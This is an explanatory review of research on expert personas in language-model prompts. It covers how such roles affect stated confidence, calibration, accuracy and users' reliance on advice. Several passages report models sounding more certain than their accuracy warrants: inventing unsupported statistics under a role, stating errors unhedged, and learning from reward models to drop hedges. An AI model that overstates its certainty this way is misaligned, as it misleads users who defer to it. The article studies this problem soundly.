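# Expert personas, expressed confidence and user deference to language-model advice

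## What an expert persona, expressed confidence and deference are

An expert persona is an instruction to a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to answer as a professional or specialist, for example "You are a cardiologist." People type these instructions themselves, and companies build them into the assistants they sell. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages the practice, according to *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, an article in Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Research on expert personas deals largely with expressed confidence, which is how certain an answer sounds, in words or in numbers, and deference, which is accepting advice because of who gives it or how it sounds, without judging its content.

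A made-up case shows how an expert persona might raise the confidence a model expresses. Someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe. If given no further instruction, the model replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and may weaken some of the tablets, so paracetamol is probably the better choice. If told to answer as a senior physician, it replies that ibuprofen raises blood pressure and counteracts antihypertensive therapy, and that paracetamol is the correct choice. The physician's version gives the same advice but drops "can", "may", "some" and "probably" and adds a technical term, and the user might well take it more seriously.

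### The suspected chain

The research starts from a suspicion that an expert persona changes how a model's answers sound, and that this raises users' trust, the attitude that an adviser is competent and honest. Greater trust would then change their reliance, which is what they do with the advice. Since the answers would be no more accurate, users would follow the same advice, including its mistakes, more readily than before. The step from sound to trust draws on the confidence heuristic, people's habit of assuming that a confident speaker is well informed.

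Any of these links could fail while the others hold, and most studies test only one. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models state higher confidence when given an expert role, with similar accuracy, but the study involved no users. Experiments with users often show them text that the experimenters have edited, without any persona. Assessing the whole chain therefore requires combining results from different models, tasks and populations, and the combined evidence is weaker than the evidence for each link. For example, a model that reports 90% confidence instead of 80% in one study may not produce the kind of sentence that impressed people in another.

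Two links in the chain already look doubtful. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports longer answers under expert roles and suggests that such roles encourage more cautious language, so the physician in the example might as easily have added qualifications as dropped them. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that personas such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on hard academic questions, which is consistent with the claim that personas leave accuracy unchanged. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, found mixed results in five clinical models. Emergency-department roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points in primary care, and the two effects largely cancelled across all cases. The claim that accuracy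 is unchanged is therefore best read as a claim about averages, which may be false for a particular task.

### Persona, label and style

"Expert AI" can refer to an instruction, a title or a way of writing, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

An expert persona is text given to the model, often in the system prompt, which a developer places before the user's questions. Users may never see it. Abdullahi and colleagues used a single sentence, "You are a" followed by the role, and held everything else fixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) uses the term "expert persona" only for personas with a stated expertise, such as "an expert in math", and not for "Alexander" or "a person with college-level education".

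An expert label is a title or description shown to the user, such as "your tax specialist" above a chat window. A company can attach one to a model regardless of what instructions, if any, the model has received. Experimenters can label one copy of a text and leave another unlabeled, so any difference in how people respond must come from the label.

A text has an authoritative style when it contains direct assertions, technical terms and few qualifications. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "expert mimicry" for citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing that reinforce an impression of authority. A model doesn't need a persona to write this way because, according to the paper, current models often default to confident and fluent prose.

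Commercial products tend to combine the persona, the label and the style. A firm that sells a "legal expert" writes the persona, displays the label and perhaps gets the style as a by-product. A customer who follows the advice may be responding to the title, the tone or the quality of the advice, and separating these influences takes a study designed to do so. Abdullahi and colleagues kept the emergency physician's role constant and added "bold" and "cautious" variants. The cautious physician sent more cases to emergency care than the bold one in two of their models and fewer in two others, so describing a persona's manner in the prompt does not reliably control what a model does.

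On the user's side, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly worded explanations in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contained an error, so users could not tell from the tone whether an explanation was right. Outside the laboratory, a confident tone may sometimes go together with right answers, and it is then fairly sensible for a user to follow it.

### Measuring how certain an answer sounds

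The simplest way to measure expressed confidence is to count hedges and boosters. A hedge weakens a claim ("might", "probably"), and a booster strengthens it ("proven", "certainly"). *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) takes this distinction from Hyland's studies of academic writing. Researchers match a text against a fixed list of these words and report their density, for example per 100 words.

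The lists differ a good deal. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, counts 57 hedges, among them "around", "quite" and "rather". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses only a dozen and discards a match if a negation comes within the three preceding words, so that "not clearly" does not count as a booster. Both methods are crude. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* counts every listed word as a hedge, even inside a quotation. Boosters are harder to count than hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) notes that its booster list may be unreliable, because words like "so", "right" and "well" have many uses besides emphasis. A reported rise in boosters is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the list.

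Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase the model writes to state how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 corresponds to a pure guess. The method works on any model, including those whose developers give no access to internal probabilities. But it captures only what the model writes, which may partly depend on how the request is phrased.

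Neither a word count nor a percentage shows whether the certainty is deserved. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, accordingly treat hedging as a communicative practice distinct from calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right, and likewise at every other level:

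$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Real models miss this mark, and the usual summary of how far they miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and then averages the absolute differences, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

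$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also define a signed calibration gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy and is positive when the model is overconfident. Their main measure is the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

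ECE requires grouping answers into confidence bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the result depends on the number of bins. It adds that a model with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE when most of its answers are right. ECE also depends on how confidence is elicited. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for answers and confidence together on expert-level chemistry questions, its ECE was 48.5 percentage points. When they asked it only to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, and collected the answers separately, its ECE fell to 16.1 points, while accuracy hardly changed (35.0% and 37.8%). Two persona studies may therefore disagree simply because they elicit confidence differently.

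Calibration is also separate from accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a predictor which always gives its overall success rate as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate of their 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score and that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. Their single human volunteer is a better example, with a Brier score of 0.105 despite being right only 70.5% of the time, compared with Gemini's 82.7%.

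### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), people rate statements such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" from 1 to 5. Measuring reliance requires recording what people do. Participants in the same study read a patient's symptoms, chose between emergency care, a routine appointment and self-care, then saw the model's advice and chose again.

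*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines the switch rate as how often people who first disagreed with the advice then adopted it. People who agreed from the start are excluded. Among the 146 participants in the health study who first disagreed, trust ratings and switching correlated at only 0.35, so trust accounts for about an eighth of the variation in who switched. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, whatever they feel about it, so a limited correlation is unsurprising. A persona study that measures only trust therefore doesn't test whether people adopt the advice.

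Where the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the person kept their first guess, and one means they fully adopted the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below zero or above one, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. With a guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 105, the weight is 2.5. The average weight also depends on whether people who changed nothing are included. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a mean weight of 0.51 among investors who revised their portfolios, and 0.41 when the 77 who changed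 nothing were counted as zeros.

A high switch rate or weight of advice may be good or bad. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object that agreement and switching do not show whether reliance was appropriate. To show that, a study has to separate cases in which the advice was right from cases in which it was wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Some of the experiments also record what people thought before they saw the advice, which distinguishes users whom the advice led to abandon a correct answer from users who did not have one.

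### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, with or without an expert persona. Its stated confidence is 70% on every answer without the persona and 85% with it. A user accepts any answer with a stated confidence above 80% and rejects the rest.

| | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Stated confidence, every answer | 70% | 85% |
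| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 10 points | 25 points |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Right answers accepted | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 40 |

Every answer in a column has the same stated confidence, so all of them fall into one bin and the ECE equals the gap. The 15 extra points carry no information about any particular answer, yet the user goes from accepting no answers to accepting all of them, 60 right and 40 wrong. Whether the user is better off depends on how much harm a mistake does and what the user would have done alone. The user may be better off with film recommendations, but probably not with drug doses. Real people have no such sharp threshold, so their acceptance should rise more gradually than in the example.

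Higher trust would do no harm if the user placed it in the right answers. If the persona instead stated 85% confidence on the 60 right answers and 30% on the 40 wrong ones, the same user, following the same rule, would accept every right answer and no wrong one, and would have good reason to trust the model more than before. The ECE would still be 21 points, because 85% is too low for answers that are all right and 30% is too high for answers that are all wrong. Confidence can therefore have a poor ECE and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is what this user needs. In the original example, the harm comes from trust rising while accuracy stays the same.

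People seem able to use hedges that distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the experimenters knew which of the system's turns were mistaken and hedged only those. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A deployed model's mistakes are not marked in advance, so its hedges can't be placed this way. When the hedges in that study came from the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, misplaced hedges also lowered people's ratings of how likely the answer was to be correct.

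## Experiments that give a model an expert role and measure its confidence and accuracy

The most direct evidence that an expert role changes a model's stated confidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who took their design from a 2008 psychology paper by Don Moore and Paul Healy. Moore and Healy had people estimate their own and other people's scores on quizzes of varying difficulty. People overestimated their own scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. They made larger errors in the same direction when estimating other people's scores, so they tended to rank themselves above others on easy quizzes and below others on hard ones.

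To see whether language models behave the same way, Xu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Meta's Llama-3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all released between February and May 2024. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who have a PhD or are working towards one.

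Each prompt contained ten questions. In one prompt, the model estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. In a separate prompt, it answered the same ten questions, giving only the option letters. The experimenters treated an estimate of 8 as 80% confidence and compared the model's confidence with the share of questions it answered correctly. They then repeated both steps for an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person".

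To compare these people with the model itself, they calculated an overplacement score:

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{other}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the estimate for the other person, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the model's accuracy when it answers in that person's role. The model's estimate and accuracy with no role are $C_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{self}}$.

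Suppose a model estimates that it can answer seven of ten questions and gets six right. It estimates that an expert would get nine right, but when it answers as an expert it again gets six. The score for the expert is (90 − 60) − (70 − 60), or 20 points. If it estimates four for a layman and still gets six right in that role, the score is −30. When accuracy is the same with and without the role, the accuracy terms cancel, and the score is the model's estimate for the other person minus its estimate for itself. The name "overplacement" is a little confusing because in psychology it usually means rating oneself too highly compared with others. Here, a positive score means that the model rated the other person too highly compared with itself.

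All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. For the randomly chosen person, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o also had negative scores, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates were fairly balanced. Accuracy stayed "relatively consistent" across the roles, so the differences in score came from the estimates. Xu and colleagues plot these results, with four more models in an appendix, but give no figures for the expert and layman roles in the text or tables. They therefore document the direction of the effect much better than its size, and "relatively consistent" accuracy could include a drop of a few points.

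### Whose confidence the models estimated

The prompts, which are also in the appendix, show that the confidence measure was the model's prediction of an expert's score, not its own stated confidence as an expert. To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To measure confidence, they described a person called A as, for example, an expert in physics, and asked the model to consider A's ability and estimate how many questions A could answer.

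It is reasonable for a model to predict that an expert will score higher than a layperson, because human experts do. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, people with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with unrestricted use of the web, according to Basil and colleagues. The model's estimate looks inflated only because the confidence measure subtracts the model's own accuracy in the role from it, and that accuracy doesn't rise when the role is an expert's.

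The prompts used by Xu and colleagues support only the claim that models predicted experts would do better than laymen, and did not do better themselves when answering as experts. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that expert personas can easily manipulate models into inflated confidence, and narrower than the common summary that models state higher confidence when given an expert role.

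Another experiment in the same paper addressed the model directly, with a prompt that began "You are a", followed by a race, a gender and an age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their estimates with the identity while their accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-4o's estimates barely changed. These identities carry no expertise, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about doctor and lawyer personas, but it does suggest that a role given in the second person can shift some models' estimates. The details are less dependable, because the paper's introduction describes an Asian persona as more confident than personas of other races, while the conclusion lists it among the personas that make most of the models underconfident.

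The models in this experiment forecast a score on ten exam questions before answering any of them, and were told to explain nothing. Even if the prompt had asked the model about itself as an expert, the forecast would not have measured how certain a reply sounds to a user. A patient who asks about a rash gets a few paragraphs about it, and how sure they sound depends on their wording. A model could forecast nine out of ten and then write a very tentative answer to each question.

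Some of the shift may also have come from the change in wording. Besides changing the role, the prompt about A introduces a third person and asks the model to consider that person's ability. Stated confidence is sensitive to such changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the effect of rewording the request for an answer with that of rewording the request for confidence, for example by changing the scale or replacing "probability" with "certainty". On a robustness score where higher means more stable, verbalized confidence reached 0.986 when the request for an answer varied and 0.913 when the request for confidence varied. Wording is less of a concern in the comparison between expert and layman, where the prompts differ only in the role, than in the comparison with the model's estimate of itself, which enters every overplacement score.

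### Answer-Free Confidence Estimation

Xu and colleagues also propose asking a model to estimate its confidence without answering as a way to reduce overconfidence. They call this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE) and compare it with several other ways of measuring confidence. In the most ordinary one, the model answers a question and reports its confidence in that answer. In another, which they call quiz-like, the model answers ten questions and estimates in the same reply how many it got right.

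The quiz-like version makes it possible to see which part of AFCE does the work. With the quiz-like prompt, GPT-4o's calibration error on expert-level chemistry was 30.6 points, roughly midway between the 48.5 of ordinary prompting and the 16.1 of AFCE. A little over half of the improvement therefore came from asking about ten questions together, and the rest from leaving out the answers. On open questions, where GPT-4o had no options to choose from, the split was very different. Xu and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of two collections of factual questions, NaturalQuestions and SimpleQA:

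| Questions | How GPT-4o stated its confidence | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | With each answer | 74% | 77% |
| NaturalQuestions | With ten answers | 74% | 78% |
| NaturalQuestions | AFCE | 74% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | With each answer | 31% | 87% |
| SimpleQA | With ten answers | 36% | 78% |
| SimpleQA | AFCE | 36% | 25% |

On NaturalQuestions there was little overconfidence to remove. On SimpleQA, asking about ten questions at once lowered confidence by only 9 points, and leaving out the answers lowered it by another 53. GPT-4o went from 56 points overconfident to 11 points underconfident. That is a large improvement, but the average confidence of 25% comes from only ten estimates, one for each set of ten questions. The paper also reports an expected calibration error of 6 points for AFCE on SimpleQA, which can't be right, because this error is never smaller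 than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.

Across the nine combinations of science subject and level, the average error fell from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama-3-70B, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The paper's column of averages swaps Claude and GPT-4o, so these averages come from the individual results.) Most of the improvement was on hard questions. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because AFCE made it underconfident, a drawback Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

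They also tried sets of five questions instead of ten and found no substantial difference. But with five questions, GPT-4o's average confidence rose from 51% to 60% on expert chemistry and from 88% to 96% on college physics.

The persona result may not fully carry over to ordinary use, because Xu and colleagues measured it with AFCE. When models give confidence together with an answer, the figure is usually between 80% and 100%, which leaves little room for an expert role to raise it. AFCE leaves more room because it produces lower figures on hard questions. An expert persona might well raise an AFCE estimate but barely change the confidence a model gives with an actual answer, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

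### Expert roles in models of 2026

These models are all more than two years old. A brief search found no experiment that gives an expert role to models released in 2026 and measures their stated confidence, though one may exist. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, but they measured the quality of answers. They started from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and wrote each request with and without the role. One pair asks for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and the versions differ only in the phrase "as a data scientist".

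Both versions contained the same checkable constraints, such as a required number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models responded, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a simulated user continued each conversation for three to five turns. A program checked the constraints, and another language model graded most aspects of the answers against checklists.

The role made all eight models worse at following the constraints, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Its effect on the depth of expert content varied much more across models. Depth rose by 7.7 points on the grading scale for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, and stayed level for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.2). Alibaba's four Qwen3.5 models gained 18 to 20 points whatever their size, while Llama-3.3-70B gained only 1. Grades for factual correctness rose for GPT-5.4 and fell for Claude. When Ji and colleagues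 had other models regrade a sample, the overall effect on correctness changed sign depending on the grader, so it is weak evidence that the role either improves or reduces accuracy.

Ji and colleagues write that when models were given a role, their answers often became "more concrete and assertive". They graded whether each answer introduced statistics, studies, institutions or quotations that nothing in the conversation supported. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of answers given under a role failed a check of this kind, and about a third of the failures were unsupported statistics. An exact percentage can make an answer sound more confident, but counting words like "certainly" would not detect this.

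The measured change was small, however, ranging from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better on the grading scale, and GPT-5.4 was among the models that improved slightly. The change disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, which suggests that a role leads a model to write more and that longer answers have more room for unsupported details. They didn't check the answers against outside sources, so an unsupported figure may still be true. They also didn't measure assertiveness, so "more concrete and assertive" is their impression from reading the answers.

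### Cautious language under an expert role

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, from May 2026, points towards more caution. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology under each of four prompts. One prompt gave no role, and another gave a general one such as "You are an expert economist". The other two used a longer role description from a library of 38, chosen either by text matching alone or by text matching followed by a language model's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

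| Quality | No role | General expert | Text match | Text match and model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |

Answers with a role scored higher for depth but lower for clarity, which included directness. They did best on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, answers without a role scored best overall.

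The evidence for "more cautious language" is weaker than these scores. It comes from reading the answers, which frequently contained extra caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations, but nobody counted the hedges. The claim also fits the longer role descriptions better than the short instruction most users would type. Safety, the score closest to caution, rose with the longer descriptions but was slightly lower with "You are an expert economist" than with no role. The longer descriptions were designed to encourage professional terminology and a style of communication suited to the field, so describing a cardiologist will presumably bring some of a cardiologist's caveats.

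This study and that of Xu and colleagues measured different things, which can explain why one associates expert roles with more confidence and the other with more caution. A model asked about chest pain in the role of a cardiologist might put the chance that the heart is the cause at 90%, then write that the patient should call an ambulance if the pain spreads, that some people with heart disease have no pain, and that only an examination can settle the matter. Most of these caveats concern what the patient should do or how patients differ, and they don't lower the estimate. Counting words like "may" and "could" would still make the answer look cautious.

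The studies also differ in their models, role prompts and tasks (one used option letters, the other paragraphs). Their results are therefore compatible, and neither can be used to correct the other. Testing whether numerical confidence and the confidence expressed in prose change together would require giving one model one persona, using the same open-ended questions for both measures, and recording both.

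The two accounts of prose are harder to reconcile. Ji and colleagues describe answers under a role as more assertive, and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* describes them as more cautious. Both could be true of the same answers, because a longer answer has room for more invented statistics and more warnings. The difference could also come from the requests, since most of the questions in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* asked for advice about matters such as symptoms and debts, which invites warnings in a way that a request for code or a clinical guideline does not. Neither study counted hedges or boosters, so the evidence doesn't show whether an expert persona changes how certain a model's prose sounds, or in which direction.

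Short factual answers would be a poor place to look for the effect, because models seldom hedge them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and coded the hedges the models used without being asked about their confidence. Most of the wrong answers were plain statements, with no hedge in 75.3% and strong wording such as "definitely" in only 2.1%.

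Hedges appeared somewhat more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), so they gave a little information about accuracy. Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed, and the share of wrong answers among the attempts rose from 39% to 52%. Yet the wrong answers contained hedges only slightly more often than before (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that was not statistically significant. These tests used no personas, but if a model's prose changes this little when it is plainly guessing, a persona could raise the confidence it reports when asked without visibly changing its ordinary answers.

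Direct instructions do change how much models hedge. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, a high-school student asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 questions in three tones. GPT-4o mini then scored the hedging in the 900 responses from 0 to 4. The average was 1.59 when the prompt invited caveats, 0.83 with the bare question and 0.21 when the prompt demanded a straight answer. On simple factual questions, the bare question already produced almost no hedging (0.07).

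This test deserves little weight. It was the student's first paper, each model answered each prompt once, and a human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o mini in only 67 of 100 sampled cases. The demanding prompt also included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers", so the fall largely shows that models follow instructions. *Demands Are All You Need* did not measure accuracy or use personas, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who tests personas. Many commercial role prompts tell the model to be both an expert and direct, and the instruction to be direct may be what removes the hedges.

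### Accuracy under an expert role

The evidence on accuracy is much better. Basil and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Google, released in 2024 and 2025, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and on 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question. They compared a prompt with no persona, experts in various fields, and three personas with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained modestly from five of them, including 8.9 percentage points from the engineer. The later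 Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so they treat the result as a quirk of one model. They treat Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond when answering as a young child in the same way.

These averages hide large changes in both directions on individual questions. When given an expert role from outside the question's field, Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined to answer in about 10 or 11 of every 25 attempts, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

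The personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, but this conflicts less than it seems to with the steady accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for their layman. The two groups had only one model in common, GPT-4o, which they tested in versions from May and August 2024. On GPQA Diamond, Basil and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy for GPT-4o only with the toddler persona. The layperson persona lowered accuracy in o4-mini on GPQA Diamond and in Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, but Xu and colleagues tested neither model.

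The prompts also differed. Basil and colleagues described "a layperson with no special training in this subject", which is closer to an instruction to get things wrong than the single word "layman" is. Their repeated trials could also detect smaller losses in accuracy. Where a layperson persona does lower accuracy, lower confidence is at least partly justified. Comparing the expert persona with no persona is fairer, because a comparison only with laypeople would then make the expert persona look more accurate than it is.

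In smaller models, an expert persona can lower accuracy even against that baseline. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave MMLU questions to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. All five models in their main comparison did worse with a matching expert persona. Three lost between 1.4 and 2.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, and a version of Qwen-7B trained to reason step by step fell from 52.6% to 34.4%. Llama's score in the social sciences dropped to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among MMLU's four options. Missing knowledge alone would not normally push a model below chance, so part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format or a habit of choosing one letter.

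Expertise doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Across the five models, the average loss was 9.4 points with the matching experts and 9.3 with all twelve of Hu and colleagues' personas, which include mismatched experts and roles such as a critic and a safety monitor. Longer descriptions reduced accuracy more than short ones. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and to 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that would fit this pattern, which is that any persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

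The same personas often helped on open-ended tasks graded by another language model. The longer expert descriptions improved writing and the extraction of information from text, but made coding worse. Hu and colleagues therefore built PRISM, which tries to use a persona only where it helps. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and compares the two answers in both orders. PRISM then trains a small add-on from the cases where the persona's answer won both times, along with a switch that decides when to use the add-on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 71.7%, the same as with no persona.

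An example from Hu and colleagues shows a model with an expert persona stating an error without hedging, although they did not measure confidence. They asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, explaining that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it stated that nine outcomes give less than 3.

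## Why a model's stated confidence can rise without its accuracy

Researchers have offered four explanations for why models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Models may copy the way people write, or learn to sound certain from human preferences. They may favour answers presented as their own. The parts of a model that produce its stated confidence may also depend little on whether the answer is right. Each explanation has experimental support, but none of the experiments gave a model an expert persona, so applying these explanations to a model told to answer as a doctor is an inference.

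A model has the same training and internal parts with or without a persona, so whatever makes it overconfident in general doesn't explain why adding "You are a cardiologist" would make it more overconfident.

### Imitation of human writing

Language models learn from text in which people often write "I'm sure" when they aren't. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested how such phrases affect accuracy by placing 50 of them, some confident and some hedged, between a trivia question and its answer. GPT-3 would have to complete "What is the capital of France? I think it's", for example. Across four sets of questions, it was right 47% of the time after an expression of uncertainty and 40% of the time after an expression of certainty. Phrases that presuppose the answer is true accounted for most of the drop. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 was right 14%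 of the time after "We realize it's" and 100% of the time after many other phrases.

One possible explanation comes from the Pile, a large collection of text that developers often used for training. In its posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. Someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's a simple error", so a confident phrase may lead a model to write like someone who doesn't know the answer. The word counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody trained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away.

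The accuracy results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 was about 8 points more accurate with hedges than with boosters, but the gap was only 3 points in GPT-4 (82.2% and 79.3%), the most capable model in the study, and later models may not show it at all. Hedges also didn't reliably improve accuracy compared with adding no phrase. On one set of questions, GPT-3 got 63% right with no added phrase, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

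A more recent sign of imitation appears in the confidence figures models give. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from 2024 and 2025 estimate people's ages at death and state how sure they were. People tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, and the six ordinary chat models did so 91% of the time. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so 61% of the time. In a separate check on three of the chat models, fewer than 1% of the internal probabilities for their answers were multiples of 5%, so the rounding seems to happen when the model writes the number down.

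Of the four explanations, imitation applies most naturally to an expert persona, because the persona tells the model whom to imitate. But imitation could make the model sound either more or less confident, since experts write both flat assertions and caveats. The 2023 experiment varied the confident words and measured accuracy, whereas a persona experiment has to vary the role and measure confidence.

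### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a chat model further after it has learned from text, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the chat model learns to leave hedges out.

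In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that training on human feedback can raise a model's stated confidence. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, hedges (expressions of uncertainty) outnumbered boosters (words like "certainly") before this training, and boosters outnumbered hedges afterwards. A public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human choices used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so people weren't rewarding them. People showed only a small preference against hedging, which was much more visible in the reward model's scores.

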